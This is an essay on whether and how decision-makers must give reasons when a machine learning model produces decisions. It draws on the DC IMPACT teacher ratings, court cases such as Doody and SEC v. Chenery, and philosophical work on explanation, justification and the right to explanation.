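# The duty to give reasons when machine learning makes the decision

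## Decisions that must come with reasons

A duty to give reasons is an obligation to tell a person why a decision about them went the way it did. Courts and many public agencies have this duty by law. Lenders, employers and doctors have it in some settings, and in others people simply expect them to explain their decisions. The duty developed for human officials, who can usually say something about what they were thinking. Many institutions now use a machine learning model for some or all of the work. Such a model is a mathematical function, fitted to past data, that turns facts about a case into a score, a label or a text. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the duty still applies when a model is used and what would satisfy it. In what follows, the decision-maker is the person or institution accountable for a decision, whether or not a model produced it,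 and the decision subject is the person it concerns.

An early dispute of this kind arose in the public schools of Washington, D.C. In 2009 the district, under its chancellor Michelle Rhee, introduced a teacher rating scheme called IMPACT. Some teachers' ratings depended partly on a "value-added" model built by the research firm Mathematica Policy Research. Such a model predicts each pupil's test result from earlier results and background facts, then compares the prediction with the actual result. If a class was predicted to average 60 points but averaged 56, the teacher's value-added score starts at minus four, before further statistical adjustments.

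The next summer Rhee moved to dismiss 302 educators. They included 241 teachers, 165 of whom had low IMPACT scores, as Sawchuk reported in *New D.C. Evaluation Process Targets Hundreds for Firing* (2010). Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics in the district, spent months asking an official how the scores were produced, and he told her to wait for a technical report. She asked him how he could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation". The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh quotes her question at the start of *The Right to Explanation* (2022).

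Bax did not claim that the scores were wrong, and IMPACT has serious defenders. Education Next's *D.C.'s high-stakes teacher evaluations raise teacher quality, student achievement* (2017) presents research by Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff as a strong case for keeping schemes like it. The defenders may be right about the schools as a whole, but a dismissed teacher would still not know why her own score was low.

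### Where people expect reasons

A court's judgment is the fullest form of reason-giving. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer writes in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) that in a typical opinion the judge states the relevant facts, recounts how the case reached the court, sets out the law and applies it. In *English v Emery* (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that a judgment is inadequate only if the losing party cannot understand why they lost or the appeal judges cannot tell whether there is a ground for appeal. Oxford University Press's *Reasons*, a set of case notes for law students, covers this ruling and eleven others, which together show how uneven the duty is.

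The leading English case on public agencies' duty to give reasons is ex parte Doody, which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in June 1993. Anyone convicted of murder received a life sentence, but in practice the Home Secretary, a government minister, set a "penal element", or tariff, the number of years the prisoner had to serve for retribution and deterrence. The trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice advised the minister, but the prisoner did not see their advice. He also could not infer his tariff from what judges usually thought, because in sample periods between 1984 and 1988, 30 to 60 per cent of the tariffs the minister set were longer than the trial judge had recommended.

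In the leading speech (available on BAILII), Lord Mustill accepted that English law recognised no general duty to give reasons for an administrative decision, but he found a duty in this case on two grounds. The first was fairness. Other prisoners routinely heard the reasons for their sentences, while the murderer was given a date without explanation. In Lord Mustill's words, "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." The second ground was practical. The courts could review the minister's decision, but a prisoner who knew only the facts of his crime and the number of years had virtually no means of finding out whether the process had gone wrong.

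According to the government's summary in Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament, the minister now had to tell prisoners what term the judges had recommended and the substance of their opinions, let prisoners reply in writing, and give reasons when he departed from the judges' advice.

Counsel for the minister argued that none of this was necessary, since the prisoner already knew the circumstances of his offence and could work out the rest. Lord Mustill replied that the prisoner knew the materials but not what the judge and the minister had made of them. A loan applicant is in much the same position if she knows her own income and payment history but not what the bank's model did with them.

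Doody left the minister with the power to fix the tariff. In 2002 the Lords held that a member of the executive could not fix it, as the LCCSA's note on *ex parte Anderson* (2002) records. The reasons given in the nine years between the two cases made the minister's decisions easier to examine, but did not settle whether he was the right person to make them.

Whether an employer must explain a dismissal depends largely on whether it needs a ground for it. In Ridge v Baldwin (1964), a police authority had dismissed an officer on a general finding of "negligence" without saying what the negligence was. The Lords reasoned that the authority would have owed him no reasons if it had been free to dismiss him at will, but it had to explain its grounds because it could dismiss him only for negligence or unfitness. Most American workers are employed "at will", so their employers can dismiss them without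 saying why.

Since the 1970s, American credit law has required lenders to state the principal reasons for turning an applicant down. These statements are much shorter than a court judgment and usually consist of a few stock phrases about missed payments or a short credit history.

Medicine is different again, because the patient normally makes the decision. The doctor's reasons (what the treatment should achieve, what could go wrong, what else is available) are there to help the patient choose. When doctors override the patient, the duty is closer to the one in Doody. In Wooder (2002), a second doctor had agreed with the first that a patient should receive an antipsychotic drug against his will. The Court of Appeal held that the patient was entitled to the second doctor's reasons, unless giving them was likely to cause serious harm to health.

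### Where nobody has to give any

Many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons, or with none, as Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*. Trial judges rule on objections by saying only "sustained" or "overruled", since explaining every ruling would stall the trial. The United States Supreme Court declines thousands of cases a year without explanation. Juries also give no reasons for their verdicts. Schauer offers two explanations: twelve people would struggle to agree on reasons, and the theory behind the jury, like the theory behind the secret ballot, rules out inspecting why anyone voted as they did.

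English judges have generally not required reasons when an application is refused. When the British Boxing Board of Control refused a man a manager's licence, the court in McInnes v Onslow-Fane (1978) held that the Board did not owe him even the gist of its reasons, because he was asking for something new and the Board could refuse him without having any case against him. The court would have treated the case differently if the Board had taken away a licence he already held.

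In cases between these poles, judges look for something odd in the result. In 1994 a dental college sought reasons for a funding council's rating of its research and lost, because the rating was not strange enough to call for an explanation. In an earlier case, an appeal board awarded Cunningham, an unfairly dismissed prison officer, less than half of what an ordinary employment tribunal would have given, without saying why. The Court of Appeal held that the board had to give reasons.

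Job applicants often had no right to reasons even before machine learning, so the complaint that machine learning is taking away a right everybody used to have is too strong. The older duty to give reasons is strongest where a decision takes away something a person already has, such as liberty or a post, and where rules limit the grounds on which the decision-maker may act.

### What reasons are for

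One purpose of requiring officials to write down their reasons is to make them think harder and keep closer to the rules. Katz and Zamir describe this as an expectation behind requiring judges to give reasons. They add that earlier studies had looked at whether giving reasons protects judges from bias, but not at whether it makes them less inclined to depart from formal rules.

A second purpose, the practical one from Doody, is to let the person affected know whether there is anything to appeal. Vredenburgh cites a standard English textbook for this purpose and for another, which is that published reasons help other people predict how the same body will decide in future. For example, a builder who reads why the planning office rejected a neighbour's extension can design one that avoids the same objections.

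Respect is harder to define. The idea is that giving people reasons treats them as able to understand a decision and answer it, while giving them only the result treats them as items to process. In Wooder, Lord Justice Sedley connected the patient's claim to reasons with the protection of personal autonomy in the European Convention on Human Rights. Lord Mustill, more wary, based the prisoner's claim on fairness and the detection of error rather than on simple humanity, pointing out that any society with prisons treats some people in ways it would otherwise call inhumane. A sceptic can go further and say that most people would rather have a correct decision than an explained one.

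The purposes of giving reasons do not always call for the same thing. Writing a confidential memo may discipline the official, but the person affected by the decision learns nothing from it. A published list of criteria helps next year's applicants but does not show whether anyone applied the criteria properly this year. A kind, plausible, invented reason may leave a person feeling respected, but it harms their appeal by leading them to contest something that played no part in the decision. Anyone who proposes to replace reasons with a machine-made explanation therefore has to say which of these purposes it is meant to serve.

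### Why a reason reaches past its own case

A reason is also almost always more general than the decision it supports. Schauer made this point in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and restated it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. If a man says he is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain, his reason covers every day with such a forecast. A doctor who says she prescribed a statin because the patient had high cholesterol has likewise given a reason to prescribe it to other patients with high cholesterol, though other considerations may outweigh that reason.

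A court's reasons also apply beyond the case it is deciding. When the Supreme Court held in Brown v. Board of Education (1954) that separate schools are inherently unequal, it condemned segregated public schools everywhere, not only in Topeka, Kansas. In Griswold v. Connecticut (1965), the Court struck down a ban on contraceptives because bans of that kind restrict privacy. Courts could then give privacy as a reason in cases that had nothing to do with contraception.

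Schauer argues that because reasons are general, giving one creates a commitment in other cases it covers. Someone who says she gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa should not be surprised when a friend asks her to support another charity that does the same. She may see a difference between the two charities or be out of money, but she owes the friend some answer. Schauer compares this to promising, since other people rely on the stated reason and it is wrong to invite that reliance and then ignore the reason. The commitment is presumptive, so a court can escape it by distinguishing the new case, but the court now bears the burden of argument.

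Courts sometimes fail to apply their reasons consistently. In Shelley v. Kraemer (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce agreements barring the sale of homes to people of certain races, reasoning that private discrimination becomes the state's own action when the state enforces it. The same reason would have covered many wills, contracts and trespass claims. The Court was unwilling to extend it that far, and lawyers call such a decision unprincipled.

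Commitment also has a drawback, because a court that gives a broad reason restricts itself in future cases whose details it cannot foresee. Schauer therefore thinks a court that gives narrow reasons, or none, may want to keep its freedom and is not necessarily lazy.

When a bank tells an applicant that her income is too low, it has, in Schauer's sense, said something about everybody with that income. If its model weighs two hundred facts and approves the next applicant on the same pay, the bank can distinguish the two cases, as a court would, but somebody has to know how they differ. If the bank refits the model to new data every few months, a reason it gave in spring may no longer be a guide to its decisions by autumn. Between refits the model is consistent, since the same inputs always yield the same score. That is a kind of generality, but nobody can learn from the score alone which similarities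 between people count.

### From past cases to a score

Suppose the bank wants to predict who will fail to repay. Its staff collect records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, which are the facts the model will take as input, and whether the borrower repaid. A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. At first the weights are arbitrary. A training program uses them to predict the outcome for each past borrower, measures how far off the predictions are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this until further adjustments stop helping. The staff then test the model on past borrowers whose records they had kept out of the training.

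With two features and invented weights, the finished model might look like this:

z = −1.0 − 0.03 × (income in thousands) + 0.8 × (missed payments)

risk of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments has z = −0.6, which gives a risk of about 35 per cent. With one missed payment, she would have z = −1.4 and a risk of just under 20 per cent.

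The bank needs a threshold to turn either number into a decision. If it refuses everyone at or above 20 per cent, the applicant loses the loan because of the second missed payment. If the threshold is 40 per cent, she gets the loan either way, even though the model is the same. Nobody at the bank chose the 0.8, but people there did choose the threshold, the features, the training records and the outcome to predict, and they can give ordinary reasons for those choices.

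Larger models follow the same pattern with far more parts. Some combine hundreds of decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Neural networks stack layers of weighted sums, and those that produce text can have many billions of weights.

### Secrecy, complexity and learned patterns

Quite different things can prevent people from knowing why a system gave its output, and the Washington scheme illustrates more than one of them.

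The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy. Days after the 2010 dismissals, The Hechinger Report tried to work out, in *Were some D.C. teacher dismissals based on flawed calculations*, how value-added scores might have figured in the termination of 26 teachers, but it could find only a guidebook from October 2009 and no technical report. Disclosure cures secrecy, and in Washington it largely did. Mathematica's *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD*, a reply to a book that had called the model a guarded corporate secret, points to five technical reports covering 2010 to 2014 and to free program code very similar to what the district used. Mathematica was defending its own model, but the reports do exist, including Isenberg and Hock's *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added in DC, 2011-2012 School Year* (2012).

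A published report does little to overcome a model's complexity. A teacher can grasp the idea of comparing predicted with actual results, but to check her own score she would need her pupils' records, the model's weights and a fair amount of statistics, and few teachers have all of that. Mistakes do happen, and HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative* describes a later episode in which some teachers' scores were miscalculated. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, complained that the district was using "whatever pops out of a black box". An expert on the teacher's side or a simpler model could help with this kind of opacity.

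The remaining source of opacity is that training produces the weights and no person writes them. In the loan example, anyone can read the formula, so neither secrecy nor complexity is the obstacle. Yet if the applicant asks why a missed payment adds 0.8 and not 0.5, the answer is that 0.8 fitted the old records best, not that an official weighed the matter. This is tolerable with two features, because people can at least see that missed payments count against her and consider whether they should. But when a model combines thousands of features, the engineers who trained it may be unable to describe the pattern it has learned.

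Vredenburgh points out that opacity did not begin with algorithms. Her other opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. Offices staffed entirely by people can be secretive, and their rules can be too complicated to follow. Machine learning adds another source of opacity, because nobody wrote the rule it uses.

### How much of the decision the score settles

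Institutions also differ in how much they leave to the model, and some automate the decision fully. On some online platforms, software continuously calculates workers' customer ratings and removes anyone whose rating falls below a set level, without a manager looking at the case first.

In other cases the score is only advice. A doctor may look at a risk estimate and then do something else, much as the Home Secretary did with the judges' recommendations before Doody. A rough test of whether a score is really advice is how often the person receiving it departs from it. The test is imperfect, because an official who nearly always follows a score may have checked it carefully each time and found it sound. But if she could not say what would make her depart from it, the score is in effect the decision.

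IMPACT was only partly automated. Mathematica objects to the picture of a mindless algorithm firing teachers, and its figures partly support that objection. Only about 20 per cent of teachers had a value-added score. For those teachers, the score made up half of the overall rating at first and 35 per cent later. Classroom observations and other measures supplied the rest, and human judgment went into every rating.

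A formula combined the value-added score with the teacher's other measures. Suppose a teacher averages 3.2 on a four-point scale on her other measures but has a value-added score of 1.0, and the district dismisses anyone rated below 2.25 (the numbers are invented). If the value-added score counts for half her rating, she gets 2.1 and loses her job. If it counts for 35 per cent, she gets 2.43 and keeps it. In the first case, the model's score outweighs the judgment of the observers who admired her teaching. The official who signs the dismissal letter can truthfully tell her that her rating fell below the line, but he may know no more than she does about why her value-added score was so low.

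## Explanation, justification and motive

A dismissed teacher who asks why she lost her job may want to know what caused the decision or whether it was right. Philosophers have separate names for the answers to these questions, and many disputes about machine-made decisions begin when someone wants one kind of answer and gets another.

### Four answers to one refusal

Suppose Nora applies for a car loan and a loan officer, working without a model, turns her down. He read her file late in the day, just after hearing that another borrower had defaulted, and would have approved it on any other afternoon. These facts give a causal explanation of the refusal, an account of what produced it. He was thinking of Nora's three job changes in two years, which he took as a sign of unreliability. That was his motivating reason, the consideration on which he acted. Page four of the file, which he did not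 read, shows that the loan would bring Nora's total debt repayments to 55 per cent of her income. Her debts are a normative reason for refusing, a consideration that counts in favour of the refusal, even though they played no part in his decision.

A justification is an account of why a decision is right or permissible, so it must address the considerations for and against it. If the bank has a sound policy of refusing anyone whose repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income, Nora's debts justify the refusal. If the policy makes an exception for applicants with a guarantor, and Nora has one, her debts still count against the loan but no longer justify the refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives a simpler example. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What one ought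 to do depends on whether either reason outweighs the other.

Suppose that Nora has no guarantor and the branch manager writes that the bank refused her because of her debts. The debts are real and the refusal is right, but the letter is false about why the officer refused her. It gives her a rationalisation, a reason offered afterwards that played no part in the decision. Nora might spend a year paying off her debts, apply again, and be refused again because the same officer still thinks badly of people who change jobs.

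Motivating reasons are often among the causes of a decision, but many causes are not reasons. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh mentions a woman who fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill. The illness explains the failure, but it was not a consideration she acted on. A motivating reason can be a good or bad normative reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a sugar tax because it will reduce child obesity, and a corrupt one who introduces the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may be good policy in both cases.

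If the bank replaces the officer with the two-feature model described earlier, the causal explanation becomes easy to give. Nora's income and missed payments, multiplied by their weights, put her risk above the threshold. The bank may also have a justification for refusing people at that level of risk. It is much less clear that there is a motivating reason, since nobody considered Nora's case.

### Reaching a conclusion and defending it

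In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between the context of discovery, in which a scientist arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, in which the scientist supports it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was no reason to accept or reject the structure, which other chemists accepted because it fitted their experiments.

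*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) applies the distinction to credit scoring. In Górski's view, the tools that computer scientists call explainable AI, such as those that report how much each feature contributed to a score, belong to the context of discovery, where they help developers look for bugs and biases. A refused applicant needs a justification, which is an argument connecting the facts of her case to the legal and contractual provisions that apply. Judges, similarly, are not expected to describe the brain activity behind their rulings. Górski also compares a bank that buys scores from an agency with a Polish court that takes advice from an expert witness. The court rarely departs from the expert's opinion, but it cannot justify its decision solely by saying that an expert gave one.

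He bases part of his case on his own research. He and a colleague showed lawyers passages of text in which software had marked the words that mattered most to its classification. The lawyers, who were used to working with arguments and evidence, were unsure how to interpret the marked words.

The parallel with science is weaker than it looks. Chemists can test the structure of benzene without caring how Kekulé thought of it. But whether Nora's refusal was proper depends partly on whether the bank really applied its criteria to her, and a justification that fits her file does not show that it did. Górski's list of what a justification should contain, taken from European data protection guidelines, includes how the bank used the applicant's profile in the decision, which is a fact about discovery. He also thinks that a language model could write such justifications from the case file and the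 output of explanation tools, perhaps supported by a layer of logical rules. Without some check on accuracy, a bank could produce a fluent defence of any refusal.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made a similar case in *Explanation and justification* (2021). She argues that most people have little interest in a model's mathematics and want to know whether a decision about them follows the rules of their community. A lender can validly justify refusing a loan by saying "It wasn't profitable to lend to you", but not by citing the applicant's race or the result of a poker game in which the loan officers used applications as chips. Hadfield also imagines scanning the loan officer's brain. The scan might truthfully show that a certain region was instrumental in the refusal, but that finding would not be a reason for the refusal, good or bad.

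She adds that causes do matter where a rule concerns them. Many rules concern what a decision was based on, such as a rule against discrimination or one against deciding applications by a game of poker. Before the bank can assure Nora that her race played no part, it must know which features moved her score and whether any of them served as a proxy for race. The brain scan is useless because it describes causes at the wrong level of detail. A justification of an individual decision will usually include some claim about what caused it, and the bank can get that claim wrong.

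### Features that predict but do not justify

Some employers' data showed that applicants who used a web browser that had not come with their computer, such as Firefox, performed better and stayed longer in the job. In *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (SCL, 2018), the lawyers Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm doubt that an employer could use this correlation to choose staff. They argue that an organisation has to show that a correlation exists, that it is meaningful, and that it is a legitimate basis for the decision.

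Defining a normative reason as a consideration that counts in favour of something leaves open whether an applicant's browser is a reason to hire them. The browser is evidence that the applicant will stay in the job. Some philosophers hold that a reason to do something simply is evidence that one ought to do it, and on their view the browser is a weak reason to hire. Others tie reasons to what belongs in good deliberation, and they could say that a fair employer would ignore the browser.

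On either view the employer has more to explain than a lender who relies on missed payments. Missed payments also only correlate with default, but a borrower who missed them has failed to do what the new lender will ask of her. She can see why they count against her, and she can respond, for instance by showing that she was in hospital that month. An applicant rejected because of her browser can dispute only whether she used it. If applicants learned that the browser mattered, they would install Firefox, and the correlation might well disappear.

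At the other extreme, a decision may need hardly any explanation. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, points out that when a video shows a driver passing a red light, a simple description of what happened is enough. Drivers already know the rule and the reason for it, so they lose nothing if the normative explanation is left out.

### An oracle that is always right

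A hypothetical bank owns a box that always shows a red light for applicants who will default and a green light for everyone else. When it shows red for Nora, the bank has an excellent normative reason to refuse her a loan, because she will default. The loan officer's motivating reason is the red light. But nobody can identify any fact about Nora that the prediction is based on.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of justification the bank might have to give. Epistemic justification concerns whether the model's outputs are reliable, which developers estimate by testing it on known data. Moral justification concerns whether using the model is acceptable in that setting. The oracle has as much epistemic justification as anything could.

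According to Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, people can trust a model that is reliable and morally justifiable even if nobody can explain it. Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Understanding is not enough for trust either. They imagine an algorithm for a transplant queue that is simple and fair, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand the rule, but learning of it would make them trust the system less. The paracetamol comparison is limited, because a patient takes the drug for her own benefit and can stop if it does not help, while Nora bears the burden of a prediction that mainly protects the bank.

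Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe Herbert, a human resources manager who has gone through the ten leading applications for a senior post and placed a candidate named April in his top three. The company's hiring system, which a trustworthy watchdog has accredited as reliable, leaves her out of its top three and gives no reason. April has excellent grades and has worked abroad, but Herbert knows that these strengths are not conclusive. The system may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. It may also have a bug, or a bias against Black women. Herbert cannot tell which, so it would be arbitrary for him to follow either the system or his own judgment, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for the choice. If he follows the system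 only when it agrees with him, the company gains nothing by having it.

If the system were a perfect oracle, Herbert should always defer to it, and his difficulty would disappear. The argument therefore depends on the system being fallible, as every real one is. Baum and colleagues also accept that a good track record can sometimes settle a disagreement, but they note that one is hard to establish in hiring, where nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

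Even a perfectly accurate prediction may not morally justify a decision. Suppose the red light correctly predicts that Nora will default, but she will default because the bank itself will raise her interest rate next year to a level she cannot pay. The bank could hardly defend refusing her on that ground, but no one can raise this objection without knowing why she will default.

In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) argues that people who ask why a bank rejected their credit card application want reasons as well as causes. He adopts a definition on which a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. He then distinguishes three degrees of opacity. In shallow opacity, only the people affected do not know why the system gave its output, and the bank could find out if it chose to. In standard or "black box" opacity, the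 bank's experts do not know either. In deep opacity, the experts could not find out however hard they tried.

Müller concludes that people working with opaque systems cannot give the justifications they owe. This is right about the steps that led to Nora's red light, but too strong about relying on the box, because a long and well-checked record is a justification for relying on it.

### The judge with a hunch

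In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, published an article on how he decided difficult cases. He studied the material, brooded over it, waited for a hunch, and came up with the reasoning later, when he wrote the opinion.

According to Babic and colleagues, American appeal judges usually examine the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without trying to discover what really moved him. Even if the trial judge is a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police, the appeal judge asks only whether the stated reasons are sound. Babic and colleagues think people should judge models in the same way, by whether normative reasons support the decision. They argue that explanation tools are supposed to provide motivating reasons but cannot.

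They make an exception for a judge who took a bribe, which is awkward for their view because a bribed judge can write a flawless opinion. Another of their examples raises the same difficulty. In a queue for kidneys, fifty older white patients in poor health are ahead of fifty young and otherwise healthy Black patients. This looks indefensible, but they say someone could argue that the result was justifiable if a fair lottery had assigned the places. If so, whether the queue is justified depends partly on how it came about.

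Hutcheson's method also differs from rationalisation because reasons found after the hunch can still change the decision. A judge may find that she cannot write a convincing opinion for her hunch, and change her ruling. She may be mistaken about herself, since people often misreport their own reasons, but the test is whether the decision would have changed if the reasons had failed. A refusal fails this test when a model scores the applicant and a separate program then writes the letter, unless the bank blocks any refusal whose letter nobody can defend.

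### Grounds the agency never used

American courts are stricter with public agencies. In the late 1930s a utility holding company was reorganising under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. While the SEC was considering the company's plans, its president, C. T. Chenery, and other managers bought preferred shares in the company. The SEC did not find that they had traded secretly or on inside knowledge, but it refused to let them convert those shares into shares of the new company on the same terms as other holders. It said courts had long forbidden people in a position of trust to trade in this way.

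In SEC v. Chenery (1943), the Supreme Court found that earlier cases did not establish the rule the Commission had applied. The government's lawyers also argued that the Commission's experience of reorganisations justified the order. The Court declined to consider whether that would have been enough, because the Commission had not decided on that basis. It held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on. The Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld the order in 1947.

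The second round mattered, even though the managers lost anyway, because Congress had given this policy judgment to the Commission, and until then nobody with the authority to make it had done so. Appeal courts are more willing to uphold a lower court's decision that is correct but wrongly reasoned, because they can work out the law for themselves. The comparison that Babic and colleagues draw with appeals therefore does not apply to agencies.

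In Chenery the Court compared the lawyers' argument with the agency's written grounds and did not ask whether those grounds were sincere. Sincerity became an issue in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that Ross had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Justice Department made its request only after Ross's staff had approached it.

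The Court accepted that, on the evidence Ross had, a secretary could reasonably have chosen to ask the question, so a justification was available. But it sent the decision back because the voting rights reason "seems to have been contrived". Agencies have to give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and an invented reason defeats that purpose. Officials may still have political reasons that they leave unstated, and courts do not normally inquire into their thinking.

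Neither ruling binds a private lender, but both describe failures that a lender could repeat. If the bank's staff only work out why Nora's score was low after she complains, their account resembles the lawyers' argument in Chenery. If the refusal letter gives a reason that the bank chose from a list because applicants tend to accept it, the letter is closer to the census case.

### Whether a model can have reasons

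Courts could ask what Ross's real reason was because he had one. Baum and colleagues think something similar is true of a model. A person's motivating reason need not be a good one, or even a fact. For example, someone may eat spinach because they mistakenly believe it is rich in iron. Usually, though, the person has to see the reason as favouring the act. Baum and colleagues do not require any awareness. On their "functional" view, a system's motivating reason is the information that plays a certain role in determining its output. Nora's missed payments would then be the model's reason for rating her as high risk.

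They want this because Herbert, to settle his disagreement with the system, needs to know whether they differ about the facts or about how the facts bear on the choice. Suppose that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the degree's value and also as a mark against April's character. Herbert, who in this version has few scruples, agrees that the bribe cancels the degree's value but sees a rich and well-connected family as an asset. If he learned only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he could not tell which of these roles the bribe had played.

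Baum and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no reasoning inside such a system to report, or none that people could follow. They suggest building a simpler model that behaves similarly on cases close to the one in question, and taking the reasons from that model.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that neither of the main philosophical accounts of reason explanations fits explainable AI. On the first, motivating reasons are causes or dispositions that involve taking something to favour an act, and it is unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to that. On the second, giving someone's reasons means showing the decision in a good light from their point of view, so the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff would call the output of these tools causal explanation, and he warns that talk of reasons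 may lead users to rely on it too much. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, defend such talk, starting from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well.

Graff's argument is more convincing for an ordinary scoring model. A thermostat also works well, and nobody needs to suppose that it has a reason for turning on the heating. Models that write out their reasoning in words raise further questions. However, whether we say that a model has reasons makes little practical difference. Herbert needs to know which information the system used, how much it counted and whether one fact cancelled another, and he could learn all of that from a sufficiently detailed causal explanation. It would not show him why a fact ought to count, because training fitted the weights to old records and nobody chose them for a reason.

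### Whose reasons are wanted

The people who designed the model and set its threshold can still give reasons for those choices, and so can the managers who decided to buy it. Müller says the present aim is to enable the people who use an AI system to explain the decisions they base on it. Expecting the system to explain its own reasoning, Müller says, would assume it has far more moral autonomy than anyone now thinks it has.

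How much decision-makers can explain depends on how they use the model. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) defends using opaque systems even in high-risk decisions, provided that the systems support the people deciding and do not reduce them to checking outputs. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that people's motives for wanting explanations of automated decisions call for something that is difficult or impossible to extract from the systems that make them. The two positions are compatible, since the first keeps a human decision-maker whose reasons are available and the second concerns decisions made by the system itself.

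When the score decides the outcome, the bank may truthfully answer that its model put Nora's risk at 35 per cent and that it refuses everyone at or above 20. That is the bank's real motivating reason and, if the model is reliable, a normative reason too. Like the Washington teacher, Nora would know the rule but not what made her fail it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists factual, normative and actionable explanations, along with an explanation of who approved a judgment and who supervises it, and warns that having one does not supply the others. Gillis and Simons argue that the form of an explanation should depend on who is justifying what to whom, which leads them towards holding whole systems to account.

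### Matching the account to the purpose

If the duty to give reasons is meant to make officials think harder and follow the rules, officials must give the reasons that motivate their decisions, and must work them out while they can still change their minds. A justification that someone else writes afterwards does not make an official more careful when deciding. When a model decides alone, the duty could have this effect only on the people who build the model, set its threshold and choose to rely on it.

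A person deciding whether to appeal needs to know the actual ground for the decision, in enough causal detail to spot a mistake in her record. She also needs to know the rule and the normative reasons that are supposed to support the decision. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh argues that the rule and its supporting reasons are usually enough to hold decision-makers to account, and that their motives are not usually required. Knowing the rule and reasons is enough when an official has misapplied a known rule. It would not have exposed the problem with the census decision, where the stated reason was respectable but was not the real one.

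Someone planning a new application mainly needs a causal explanation. Nora wants to know how the bank treats people in her position and which changes would tend to improve her chances, whether or not she agrees with its policy. Knowing what the officer thought of her job changes would help only if he, or others who think like him, will read her next application.

If respecting Nora means treating her as someone who can respond to a decision, it requires a justification that the bank accepts and will defend to her. A list of weights gives her little to respond to. For the bank's reason to commit it in other cases, as Schauer expects, the bank has to keep acting on that reason after it sends the letter.

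## The argument from the affected person's interests

A teacher who cannot find out why her score was low cannot show that it was mistaken, work out how to raise it, or argue that the district should score teachers differently. Kate Vredenburgh calls the ability to do such things informed self-advocacy. In *The Right to Explanation* she argues that people have a moral right to explanations because they cannot advocate for themselves without them. Her argument has five premises:

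1. A person has a right to something if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and comes at a tolerable cost.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy when they deal with hierarchical institutions they cannot avoid.
3. Opacity threatens that interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives would.
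5. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

If all five are true, people have a right to explanations from these institutions, whether a model or a committee makes the decisions.

### When a cost is tolerable

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On his view, rights limit the discretion of people and institutions because unlimited discretion would have unacceptable results. A burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it.

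Scanlon's test can give a different answer from adding up costs and benefits. Suppose explaining refusals would cost each of a bank's customers three dollars a year and save a handful of families from losing a mortgage through a clerical error. If the bank has enough customers, the three dollars add up to more than the families would lose. Scanlon's test compares one customer's complaint about three dollars with one family's complaint about its home, and the family's is much stronger. In an interview with Stanford in June 2020, Vredenburgh warned that a cost-benefit analysis that ignores the moral importance of explanations might recommend present practice, in which employers do not have to explain why they fire people.

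### Why self-advocacy matters

Informed self-advocacy has three parts. Representation means getting decision-makers to consider one's interests, for instance by commenting on a proposed rule. Planning, which Vredenburgh calls agency, means learning what the rules reward and acting accordingly, often over years. Accountability means making decision-makers answer for mistakes and unfair treatment. Planning depends on accountability. Nora, the refused loan applicant, has little reason to spend two years paying off her debts if a clerical error could lead to another refusal and she could do nothing about it.

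These abilities matter in hierarchies because the people at the top have authority over everyone else but do not know everything the others know. They may make rules for bad reasons, or without knowing what people need. Vredenburgh limits the right to institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute goods too important to forgo. In her view, such institutions are neither legitimate nor fair unless people can advocate for themselves. It is wrong to punish people who had no chance to learn and follow the rules, and a competition for jobs is unfair if only some competitors can find out what employers want.

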